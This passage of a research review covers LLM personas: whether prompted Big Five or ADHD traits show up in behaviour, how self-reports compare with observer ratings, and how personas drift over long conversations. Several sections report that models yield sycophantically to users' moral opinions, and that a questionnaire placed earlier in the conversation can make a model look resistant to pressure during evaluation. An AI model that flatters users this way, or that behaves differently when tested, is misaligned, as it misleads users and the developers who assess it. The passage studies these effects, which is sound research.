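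Most of the shortfall came from chatbots told to be extremely introverted, careless, incurious or neurotic. The first three groups each averaged above the midpoint of 3, as if they were mildly outgoing, organised and curious. The neurotic group averaged 2.76, on the calm side of the scale. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model may suppress anxious behaviour while it works on a task. The chatbots' jobs probably contributed too, since a tutor has to explain things at some length and a trip planner has to keep track of the itinerary.

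Neuroticism still did reasonably well by the human standard of rank order, since chatbots with a neurotic prompt came across as more anxious than those with a calm one. But a chatbot specified as "extremely anxious" that came across as slightly calmer than average would still not be what its developer asked for.

Zou and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the partners' ratings from the conversations. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 80 per cent of the transcripts and ratings, then had it rate the chatbots in the remaining 20 per cent. Its ratings correlated with the partners' at .77 for agreeableness and .52 for conscientiousness, compared with .58 and .25 for the chatbots' self-reports. The transcripts evidently contained signs of conscientiousness, or at least of what partners took for it, that the questionnaires did not capture.

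For extraversion, the trained model reached .28, barely better than the self-reports' .20. Perhaps partners disagreed about what an extraverted chatbot sounds like, or 400 transcripts were too few to learn from. The trained model was tested on only about 100 conversations, while the self-report figures cover all 500, so small differences between the two mean little.

### Extraversion in livelier company

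Huang and Hadfi's experiment suggests that GPT-4o can convey extraversion to people in conversation. They assigned each persona a level from 1 to 6 for each of the five traits. Each persona then talked to a series of other GPT-4o agents, which played friends, relatives and colleagues in everyday scenes. A language model had written these scenes to bring out the persona's character, and the prompt also told the personas to make sure their traits showed.

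Human readers' ratings of extraversion correlated .79 with the personas' self-reports, compared with .20 in Zou's study. The correlations were .63 for agreeableness, .47 for conscientiousness, .22 for neuroticism and −.25 for openness. With only 16 personas, the true correlation for extraversion could easily be .50, though that would still be well above Zou's figure. The result for openness is compatible with no relationship or a weak positive one.

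Several differences between the experiments may have made extraversion easier to detect in Huang and Hadfi's. Every persona had an assigned level of extraversion, while only a fifth of Zou's chatbots did. The readers saw five dialogues per persona, and Huang and Hadfi averaged two readers' ratings. The scenes gave people something to be sociable or withdrawn about, which is the first step in Funder's account of accurate judgement, and a lesson on a complex topic may not. The readers also only observed the personas and didn't have to get anything done with them, so they may have noticed more.

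One published dialogue shows the limits of an extreme prompt. "Ethan" had the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7 out of 5. When his mentor asked for advice about project resources, Ethan suggested sticking with the current approach and apologised for not being more help. The agents who had talked to him rated him 3.0 on average. His prompt also specified low openness and extraversion, and he came across as more timid than hostile. Zou's disagreeable chatbots, which had no other trait to weaken the instruction, left a much worse impression.

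### Newer studies of people talking to personas

Two experiments from 2026 also had people talk to prompted chatbots, though neither asked them to rate the Big Five.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a contested topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with GPT-5. Half talked to an extraverted version and half to an introverted one. On a questionnaire, the extraverted version scored 5.00 for extraversion every time and the introverted one averaged 1.27. An LLM judge identified the right version in 47 of 50 conversations with a simulated user. Because the assigned version and the judge's verdict each have only two possible values, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of .88.

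The human participants reacted much less strongly. They rated the extraverted version's warmth at 3.42 and the introverted version's at 3.03. The margin of error on that difference implies a standard deviation of about 1.1, so r is roughly .18. Participants also took slightly more turns with the extraverted version (6.25 versus 5.68), but found the two about equally competent and trustworthy.

Warmth is at best a partial measure of extraversion, since a quiet person can be warm. The study therefore can't show that people failed to notice how outgoing the chatbot was, and Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far participants perceived the intended personality. The study does show that an LLM judge's check of a persona poorly predicts how much the persona will affect its users. The judge was asked to choose between two labels, while the participants were focused on an argument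 about taxes.

Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with GPT-4o. The chatbot was prompted to be low, medium or high on all five traits at once, with emotional stability replacing neuroticism. Before the study, they tested their prompts on every combination of levels, and 92.3 per cent of the questionnaire scores fell in the intended band. All the misses involved a medium level.

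Users rated the chatbot on six qualities, including likeability, trust and intelligence. The assigned level accounted for between 4 and 10 per cent of the variation in each. Median likeability was 4.8 out of 5 for the medium version, 4.3 for the high version and 4.0 for the low one. Because the ratings rise and then fall, a plain correlation between level and likeability would largely miss this pattern. Low agreement between a persona's trait scores and its users' satisfaction could arise in the same way, even if users perceived the trait perfectly. Zou and colleagues treat such low agreement as evidence against self-reports.

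The 4.0 for the low version is surprising because most people liked an assistant whose prompt specified that it be disagreeable, introverted, careless, unstable and incurious. Zou's disagreeable trip planners, also GPT-4o, averaged 1.50 for agreeableness. Likeability and agreeableness are different scales, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the prompts' wording mattered. Rahman and Desai surrounded the personality with detailed rules for guiding the user through the plan, whereas Zou and colleagues used "extremely" five times and then reminded the model to let the personality adjectives guide its replies.

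## Personas in tests of risk, honesty, bias and conformity

A rating of a chatbot depends partly on who gives it. Many psychological tasks, such as card games that measure risk-taking, avoid this problem by producing a fixed score. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models several of these tasks and compared the scores with the models' questionnaire answers. They found little sign that the models behaved as they described themselves. Much of the same team ran a second study in 2026 to find out why.

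### A card game and a moral dilemma

Han and colleagues tested 12 models trained to follow instructions, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning self-control and persistence towards goals.

The team adapted the Columbia Card Task to measure risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number of good and bad ones. Each good card adds points, while a bad card deducts points and ends the game. The model replies only with the number of cards it would turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk.

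The game has a best number of cards to turn over, which complicates its use as a test of personality. Suppose 31 cards add 10 points each and one subtracts 255. After k safe cards, the bad card is among the remaining 32 − k, so turning over another gains points on average as long as 10 × (31 − k) is more than 255. That is true up to k = 5, so the best choice is six cards. The model's goal in the prompt is to maximise its points, so a cautious character and a bold one might both choose six.

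Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with whatever the user thinks. The test for it was adapted from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of a line after hearing several others give an obviously wrong answer. The models answered yes or no to a moral dilemma with no agreed solution, then saw it again with a user's opinion that the opposite answer was more ethical. The score was how often a model switched answers.

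Two more tasks tested honesty and bias. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, half of them involving invented names or things, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then saw its answer and rated its confidence again. Overconfidence and inconsistent ratings counted against it. In the bias task, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, such as Black and White people, and the score measured how closely its choices followed stereotypes.

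### Links that ran in both directions

In the first part of the study, the models had no persona. Each model took every test 27 times, three times under each combination of three bland system prompts (one of them blank) and three settings for output randomness. The team then checked whether a model's task scores were related to its trait scores, and whether the relationship ran in the direction that research on people would suggest.

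About 24 per cent of these links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant links were in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

However, 27 reruns of one model are a poor substitute for 27 people, because nothing in the design gave the model a different personality in each run. The trait scores therefore varied little, which lowers any correlation. A system prompt that happens to shift both the questionnaire answers and the task behaviour can also easily produce a link between them in an arbitrary direction.

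The direction of the links between traits and behaviour in humans is not very certain either. Han and colleagues expected extraverted, agreeable and neurotic models to conform more often, and open ones less often. But in *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern and found that openness was the only Big Five trait convincingly related to conformity. They also describe an experiment by Kosloff and colleagues in which 102 female students publicly rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were. The students who conformed most were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic.

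Kosloff's result for neuroticism is the opposite of what Han and colleagues expected. Across the 12 models they tested, higher self-reported neuroticism went with less sycophancy. They counted this as a mismatch with people, but it agrees with Kosloff, so some of their mismatches may reflect doubtful predictions about people. Higher openness also went with less sycophancy, as they had expected. Higher conscientiousness did too, which is the reverse of Kosloff's finding.

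Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links between traits and behaviour, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68 per cent of cases and Qwen3-235B in 82 per cent, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above 50 per cent.

### An agreeable persona and a stubborn score

The second part of the study is more relevant to assigned traits because it used persona prompts. Han and colleagues described the agreeable persona with three adjectives, as in "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They tried three wordings of the instruction and compared each with the model's default behaviour.

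In these results, β is the slope in a logistic regression that predicts from a score whether a run had the persona. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted the persona, with a β of 3.95, so each standard deviation increase in the questionnaire score multiplied the odds that the run had the persona by about 52. Sycophancy, the model's willingness to change its answer, did not significantly predict the persona (β = 0.03, p = .67), and each standard deviation increase multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

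A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation (β of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no reliable effect on the card game (−0.14 to 0.20).

The effect on sycophancy varied across the three prompt wordings, from close to zero (β = −0.05) to β = 0.32, and at least one of the values was highly significant. If the groups with and without the persona were equal in size, a β of 0.32 would correspond to a correlation of about .16, which is roughly what a psychologist might expect between a trait and a single act in people.

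There are two reasons to expect a small effect here, even from a model that plays its character well. First, the test compared the persona with a default assistant, which is already fairly agreeable. The experiments with Facebook updates and job-related chatbots compared opposite extremes, which makes any effect larger. Second, a supportive and compassionate person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees. In Buss and Craik's terms, changing one's answer to a dilemma may be a marginal example of an agreeable act, just as visiting a museum alone is a marginal example of an aloof one.

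### When agreeableness does predict agreement

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) got a very different result with a wider range of characters in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 personas, each described in 50 to 100 words, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen small open models rated each character's agreeableness on 40 questionnaire items, then played the character in reply to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Software used key words to score each reply as agreement (1), partial agreement (0.5) or disagreement (0).

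In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation was .87 for Llama 3.1 8B and .85 for OLMo 3 7B, but only .22 for MiniCPM4 8B. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, went the other way (−.48), although its personas barely differed from one another in how often they agreed. (The abstract gives a largest effect size of d = 2.33, but the highest value in the results is 1.28.)

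Some of these correlations are far higher than any in the human literature, mainly because the personas covered a very wide range of agreeableness and each persona's score was an average over thousands of replies. The descriptions also included a communication style, so a persona described as confrontational had more or less been told to disagree.

The two studies could both be right. In all nine models with a positive link, personas on average agreed with the user less than the same model did with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B scored .36 by default and .05 on average across the personas. A linear fit to its results predicts a score of only about .24 even for a maximally agreeable persona. Taking on any persona seems to have made the model less sycophantic, and being agreeable offset only part of that drop.

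Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with no persona, so the two effects could have cancelled out if something similar happened in the moral dilemmas. Comparing agreeable with disagreeable personas would avoid this problem. This explanation is only a possibility, because the tasks differed and three adjectives describe a character in much less detail than 50 words do.

### Questions about one specific act

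Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, so the follow-up study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a more specific questionnaire would predict them better. Kocielnik and most of his earlier colleagues gave similar versions of the four tasks to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

Their questionnaire came from the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, the best guide to what people will do is what they intend to do, and an intention has three sources:

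- Attitude: whether the person thinks the act is a good idea.
- Subjective norm: whether the person feels that others expect it.
- Perceived behavioural control: whether the person feels able to do it.

Each planned-behaviour question specifies an action, its target, the setting and the time. A Big Five item might measure whether someone is cautious in general, whereas a planned-behaviour item measures whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this card game. A 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner found a correlation of about .47 between such intentions and people's behaviour.

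In the first experiment, each model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, so its answers were still in its input. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent. Across the card game, the conformity task and the honesty task, answers to the planned-behaviour questions had an average correlation of .40 with what the model did.

That average covers two kinds of question for each task. It is about .43 if we count only questions about intentions, which are the most comparable to the human figure of .47, and about .36 if we count only the kind the team had named in advance as most relevant to each task. The difference is large for conformity, where behaviour correlated .47 with intention but only .19 with subjective norm, the kind named in advance.

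The correlation also varied greatly between models. Averaged over all four tasks, it was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had just endorsed.

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. For the same three tasks, the most predictive trait correlated only .06 or .07 with behaviour. Of 88 links between traits and tasks, three were significant, and two of those ran in the wrong direction.

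This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it looks. As in the earlier study, the models had no personas, and the runs differed only in settings such as randomness and bland system prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues measured openness twice under identical settings, in separate conversations, and the two sets of scores correlated at .01. Differences in openness between runs were therefore almost pure noise and could hardly predict anything.

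Comparing whole models is closer to comparing people, and here a Big Five trait did show a link with behaviour. Models with higher average self-reported neuroticism turned over fewer cards on average, with a standardised slope of .63. With only 11 models and several links tested, this is at most a hint.

### The same questions in another conversation

People usually answer a questionnaire on one occasion and act on another. To imitate this, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in a new one, with the same settings but no record of the earlier answers. The table shows the correlations between the models' planned-behaviour answers and their behaviour, using attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

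| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

For conformity, the link between self-description and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. The models described themselves similarly in both conversations (the two sets of answers correlated .59), so their behaviour had changed. Models almost never gave way to the user after answering questions about independent judgement in the same conversation. When the questionnaire was in another conversation, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave way in roughly 75 to 100 per cent of cases.

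The questionnaire had evidently worked as an instruction. Reading several questions about following its own judgement prompts a model to do so, whatever it would otherwise have done. A developer who tested for sycophancy this way could conclude that a model resists pressure to agree, and release it without knowing that it agrees with nearly everybody when it hasn't first read the questionnaire.

It also shows that a prompt can change how much models conform. Questions about independence had a very large effect, while adjectives such as "supportive" and "compassionate" had barely any in the earlier study. The comparison is loose because only four models, including Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were in both studies. But it suggests that a persona prompt changes conformity when it mentions conformity, and that describing a persona as kind doesn't readily make a model more deferential.

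The link for honesty mostly held, but the .53 is not typical of the models. The correlation was .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen3-235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but .15 or below for seven others. With all tasks combined, only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a clearly positive link between separate conversations. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14, although its answers had looked the most human in the earlier study.

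The negative correlations for bias seem to mean that models with fairer intentions produced more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try so hard to suppress a bias that they strengthen it. The scoring may offer a simpler explanation, because the team asked each model about two opposite policies, sorting words without bias and sorting them by quick intuition, and scored its behaviour by how well it matched the policy it was asked about.

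Suppose a model rates its intention to be unbiased at 5 and its intention to go by intuition at 2, then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way both times. Its behaviour matches the first intention badly and the second well, so the higher rating goes with the poorer match and the correlation is negative, although the behaviour never changed. The models' actual behaviour on this task was almost identical from one conversation to the next (.98). On this reading, they approved of fairness but stereotyped anyway, and there is no sign that trying harder to be fair made the stereotyping worse.

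### Thirty characters who had no reason to gamble

Kocielnik and colleagues then asked whether a persona would restore the link between how a model describes itself in one conversation and how it behaves in another. A model with a definite character might stay in line with it in both, even without a record of the first.

Personas made self-reports more consistent. The correlation between openness scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61, and answers about planned behaviour also became more repeatable. But personas did not create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked one. The correlation between the two rose only from −.07 to .09 for conformity, and it fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. The fall for honesty was mostly because the three models with the highest correlations dropped to between .64 and .79.

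The team chose 30 personas that varied in background, occupation and personality from PersonaHub, a public collection of general character descriptions. None assigned a particular trait level. A description of a retired music teacher with an interest in local history, for example, gives a model plenty of material for answering an openness questionnaire, but no reason to turn over nine cards instead of six. The personas widened the spread of planned-behaviour answers by only about a fifth, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

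The experiment shows that giving a model a character doesn't by itself make its stated intentions predict its behaviour. The prompts assigned no traits, so the result isn't evidence that models fail to act out assigned traits. A direct test would use prompts such as "extremely cautious" and "extremely reckless", then count the cards.

With personas, the Big Five scores were no longer noise, but their links with behaviour in the tasks hardly improved. The only hint of a change was that openness predicted risk-taking somewhat better when the questionnaire and the card game were in the same conversation.

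### People's questionnaires and task scores

These correlations mean little unless we know how well questionnaires predict people's behaviour on the same kind of task. Dang, King and Inzlicht's 2020 review, *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, covered large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. In each area, questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same thing correlated only between 0 and .20. More recently, *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that people's performance on a stop-signal task, a common test of self-control, was largely independent of their questionnaire scores.

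Dang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that many tasks are unreliable, in the sense that they don't put people in the same order when they take the test again. Unreliability lowers a correlation by a known amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the task)

Here reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. Many tasks have low reliability because their designers wanted everyone to respond alike. In the Stroop task, people name a word's ink colour, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "green" is printed in red. This makes the experiment dependable but leaves few differences between people to measure.

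The second reason is that questionnaires measure how people usually behave in everyday life, while tasks measure how well they can do in one unusual situation. Dang and colleagues give the example of people who score high on narcissism or psychopathy. They report little empathy, yet do no worse than others on reliable tests of it. They seem able to empathise but not inclined to.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on risk-taking from 579,114 people. The average reliability was .61 for questions about willingness to take risks and .25 for risk tasks. Even if the questions and tasks measured the same thing, they could then correlate no more than √(.61 × .25), or about .39. They correlated at about .10 or less. Correcting for unreliability raises .10 to only about .26, so low reliability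 cannot be the only reason for the weak correlation. The review also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in how well measures agreed.

The human figure for honesty may be lower still. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who said they monitored their own thinking closely were, if anything, worse at knowing which of their answers to a reasoning test were right. The honesty scores of the three best models followed their self-reports much more closely, though only the models' self-reports were about the task itself.

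### How much of the null result people would also produce

Most of the failure of the Big Five is to be expected, given how weakly traits predict behaviour in people. If people's attitudes to risk correlate at .10 with their performance on a risk task, a correlation of .06 for models is not very disappointing. A psychologist who gave students the same questionnaires and tasks would probably have found weak links too, although the title *The Personality Illusion* suggests a contrast with people.

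Weak human-like links are less able to explain the mixture of directions. If the true correlation were .10 in the human direction for every link, and each test rested on 27 independent runs, about 8 per cent of the tests would reach significance, and roughly nine in ten of those would run in the expected direction. Han and colleagues found three times as many significant links, and nearly half ran the other way. Arbitrary effects of system prompts, or wrong predictions about people, might produce that pattern.

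The low correlations between traits and behaviour in humans also don't explain why a persona prompt changed questionnaire answers but not behaviour on the task. Those correlations concern existing differences between people, whereas here the researchers made a change and looked for its effects. Unreliable tasks don't explain the result either. Dang and colleagues point out that the tasks that are worst at ranking people are often good at detecting the effect of an experiment, because everybody responds to it in the same way. For example, group pressure in Asch's task produced wrong answers about a third of the time in Bern.

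People also change their behaviour when told to act out a trait. Observers in the room rated Fleeson's students as more extraverted, although the students' own ratings changed far more. Models are therefore not unusual if their self-reports change more than their behaviour, but they would be if only their self-reports changed. The right comparison would be to tell people to be agreeable, supportive and compassionate, then give them the moral dilemmas. If they held to their judgements as often as they did without the instruction, the models' result would match the human one.

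Until someone does that, the most likely explanation is that the questionnaire exaggerates the effect of the prompt, because "agreeable" and "compassionate" are very close to the wording of its items, and that the dilemma understates it. The dilemma tests a behaviour that those adjectives don't describe, and it compares the persona with an assistant that already tends to please people.

### Whether the questionnaires measure the same thing in models

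All of this assumes that a model's questionnaire score means roughly what a person's does, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues dispute in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They tested for measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire's items relate to one another and to the trait in the same way in two populations. Without it, equal scores needn't indicate equal levels of the trait.

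Researchers who gave models a standard 50-item Big Five questionnaire found that the models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", which people rarely do. A factor analysis of the models' answers also didn't produce the five groups of items that appear in human data. The researchers conclude that the results of such tests, given in the usual way, can't be used to infer a model's personality.

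A weak link between self-report and behaviour may be poor evidence of whether models act in character, because the questionnaire might be measuring something else, such as a habit of agreeing.

Kocielnik and colleagues reply to part of this objection with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to the items for one trait correlate. About half of the items on some scales are reversed, so a model that agreed with everything would give contradictory answers and get a low alpha. With personas, the average alpha was between .79 and .86 for the five traits, almost the same as in people (.79 to .88). Without personas it was lower, and only .24 for extraversion, largely because GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical answers every time.

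So the models' answers were coherent when they had a character to describe, which is what matters for persona prompts. But alpha can't show that the five traits are distinct. A model that treated every trait as part of being generally pleasant would get a high alpha on all five. Zou's chatbots partly fit this pattern, since their extraversion and openness scores correlated at about .7.

The objection is also weaker for planned-behaviour questions, because they don't depend on the Big Five structure. Attitude, perceived control and subjective norm predicted intention in the same order of strength in personas as in people. Attitude predicted intention more strongly in personas (about .7 to .8) than in people (.49), perhaps because models' answers distinguish less between approving of something and intending to do it.

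## Eighteen turns in character: what the persona says of itself and what observers see

Most of the experiments so far measured each persona once, after a single task or a short conversation. But someone who practises tutoring on a simulated student talks to it for longer, and a character that is obvious in the second reply may have faded by the ninth. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) followed personas through longer conversations. At several points, the persona filled in a questionnaire about itself, and other language models filled in the matching observer form from what the persona had written.

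### A clinical profile

The personas had low, moderate or high symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD): inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. ADHD is not a Big Five trait, although the missed deadlines and unfinished projects in the prompts closely resemble low conscientiousness. The team chose ADHD because language models tend towards agreeable, average answers, so a profile far from the average is a harder test. Psychologists also have a validated ADHD scale with parallel forms for the person and an observer. The team used 12 items, each scored 0 to 3, so the self-rating and the observer rating both run from 0 to 36.

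One version of the prompt set the level with adverbs, describing the high persona as "frequently" losing focus and the moderate one as "sometimes" doing so. A second version gave ratings out of seven, and a third reworded the first. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played each persona and also did the tasks with no persona.

In the first experiment, the model described a typical workday and then rated itself. Three LLM judges, which had not seen the persona prompt, scored the description. The team ran every combination of model, persona and prompt 50 times. In the second, the persona talked to a neutral partner, another model that asked simple open questions. The team took scores at turns 6, 12 and 18. Each message from either speaker counts as a turn, so the persona had replied nine times by turn 18.

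| Persona | Workday description: self | Workday description: observers | Conversation, turns 6 and 18: self | Conversation, turns 6 and 18: observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | 28.2 and 28.4 | 17.5 and 14.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.8 and 16.8 | 13.2 and 10.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 | 14.9 and 15.3 | 1.4 and 1.8 |

### The right order at a lower level

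In the workday descriptions, the persona explained 92 per cent of the variance in self-reports and 90 per cent in observer scores. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt explained very little. By that standard the personas followed their prompts almost perfectly, but the high personas rated themselves nine points higher than observers did.

Both things can be true because a correlation measures whether scores vary together around their averages, regardless of how high those averages are. If observers gave every persona half of its self-rating, the correlation would be 1, even though a persona that rated itself 30 would get a 15 from observers. Across the three assigned levels, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about .90 between self-reports and observer scores, even if the two are unrelated among personas with the same level. Reporting only that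 correlation would leave out the nine-point difference.

The gap between groups is more informative here. High and low personas rated themselves 27.8 points apart, and observers rated them 19.7 points apart, so about 71 per cent of the self-reported difference was visible to observers. For Zou's chatbots, the share was about the same for agreeableness and far lower for the other four traits. The task probably made the difference easier to see, since it invited the personas to mention moments of distraction and frustration.

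The models without a persona rated themselves 14.7, not far below the moderate personas, but observers saw almost no symptoms in them. A self-rating of about 15 can therefore go with plainly visible symptoms or with almost none, and a developer can't tell which from the questionnaire alone.

Some of the gap between self-reports and observer scores comes from how the two are measured, not from poor acting. Observers can't see inner restlessness unless the persona mentions it, and a symptom that never comes up scores zero. The persona, however, answers the questionnaire with its own description still in the input. Some items, such as one about lacking faith in one's abilities, have no counterpart in the prompt, so matching words isn't enough to answer them, but knowledge of what usually goes with ADHD may be.

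### Five psychologists and twenty descriptions

To check the LLM judges, the team asked five psychologists to score 20 of the workday descriptions on the same observer form, without knowing the personas. The intraclass correlation between the psychologists' average scores and the judges' average scores was .95. This measure of agreement drops if one set of raters scores consistently higher than the other, even if both rank the descriptions in the same order.

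The check is small, though, and the margin of error runs from .57 to .99. Eight of the 20 descriptions came from low personas or from models with no persona. Nearly anyone would score those close to zero, which makes good agreement easier to reach. All 20 came from the first experiment, so the psychologists never scored a conversation. In the conversations, agreement among the judges fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Some of that drop is expected as the personas become more alike, but the later scores are still less certain.

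### Nine replies later

Self-reports hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18, but observer scores fell by 3.5 points for the high personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones, nearly a fifth in each case. This weakening of an assigned character over a conversation is called persona drift.

A correlation would again have made the change look minor. Going by the published averages, the correlation between assigned level and observer score fell only from about .90 to .83, because the low personas stayed near zero and largely preserved the ranking. But high personas became much harder to tell from moderate ones, as the standardised difference between the two groups (d) fell from about 1.3 to 0.8.

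High personas lost 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 4.8 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1.6 with Claude and 1.3 with Gemini. The three judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT 5.1. A bias towards their own writing could help explain the small losses for Claude and Gemini, but not why GPT 5.1's personas faded most.

Self-reports do not always stay flat either. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) also measured personas at intervals through long dialogues, using the Big Five Inventory, and their scores moved away from the assigned character and towards those of the same model with no persona. The shift was clearest in dialogues with a goal. The dialogues stayed well within the models' input limits, so the persona prompt was still in the input throughout.

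Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list several reasons why observer scores might fall even if the character had not weakened. The conversation may drift from topics that bring out symptoms. A neutral partner gives the persona little to react to. Since the judges read everything written so far, they may have scored a long text differently from a short one. Two follow-up studies are relevant to these explanations.

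### A script that keeps asking

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, published in May, had five models play students telling a friend about their school day. This time the judges scored only the latest three exchanges at each point. Observer scores for high personas still fell, from 16.0 to 12.0, so the growing length of the text can't be the main reason. (The study also reports free conversations about a workday, but their averages match those of five of the January models to the first decimal. They appear to be the same conversations, so only the school day counts as new evidence.)

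Other personas answered nine scripted questions about a long lecture, group work and homework, including two follow-ups on each topic, such as "What do you mean by that?" With the script, the high personas' scores fell only from 18.2 to 18.1, and the moderate personas' scores also fell by just 0.1. The team describes this as a 97 per cent reduction in drift.

Besides structuring the conversation, the scripted condition added an instruction to the persona prompt to answer in a way consistent with "your ADHD symptoms". Its questions also asked about problems, such as whether the student had any challenges in working with others. Under the script, observer-form scores for students with no assigned ADHD level rose from 6.0 to 8.5, while in free conversation they stayed just under 3. Scores for low personas remained close to zero, so the script did not produce symptoms in a character whose prompt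 ruled them out, but it may well have kept eliciting them from the other personas.

The script also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the friend in the free conversations, with questions that came from no model. That could matter, because models take on each other's habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates and found that each model, paired with a copy of itself, settled into its own recognisable way of talking whatever the topic. When they paired different models, each tended to move towards its partner's style, some much more than others. An attentive, orderly friend may gradually make a scatterbrained persona more orderly, though nobody has tested that on these personas.

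### Reminders

In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues tried to stop the drift with extra prompts (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*). Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played high and moderate personas in 1,200 conversations about a school day, each 28 turns long. Judges scored every block of four messages separately, using a different observer scale that ran from 0 to 54.

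Some personas got a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, some got their whole description again, and some got an instruction about specific behaviours. A separate model wrote the behaviour instructions by comparing the persona's current score on each item with its starting score, then suggesting what to show more or less of. Each prompt stayed in the persona's input only for its next reply.

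| Extra prompt | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Reminder | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| Whole description again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| Specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without intervention, the personas lost almost three-quarters of their visible symptoms. Every kind of prompt slowed the loss, but none stopped it. Intervening only after a score had dropped worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

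The 87 per cent reduction applies only to the decline after the second scoring point, because no prompt could take effect earlier. The personas had already lost roughly eight points by then. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions cut the fall from about 20 points to about 8, or by around 60 per cent. The instructions also targeted the same items that the judges scored, so part of the gain may be specific to those items.

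Still, these results rule out one explanation for the May experiment, that the scripted personas stayed steady because of the added instruction to respond consistently with their ADHD symptoms. Every persona in September had a similar instruction, and the free conversations drifted badly anyway.

Wandering off topic also looks like a weaker explanation. Leins and colleagues told the friend to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, yet the scores fell further than in any earlier study. A distractible persona could lose the thread, change the subject or answer before the question is finished, whatever the topic. It could do so even in a homework chat that spends ten messages on one maths problem, which gives few openings to mention a lost timetable.

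The plain reminder is perhaps the most informative case. It only repeated information already in the persona's input, yet the decline slowed. At least some of the drift therefore seems to happen because the model relies less on a description it still has.

### A direction towards the default assistant

One proposed explanation is that a persona may slip because the model returns to its default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how close a model is to this default from its internal activity.

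As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, a word or piece of a word. Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as themselves. They averaged the numbers for each role. The direction they were after is then a simple difference:

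v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity across the roles)

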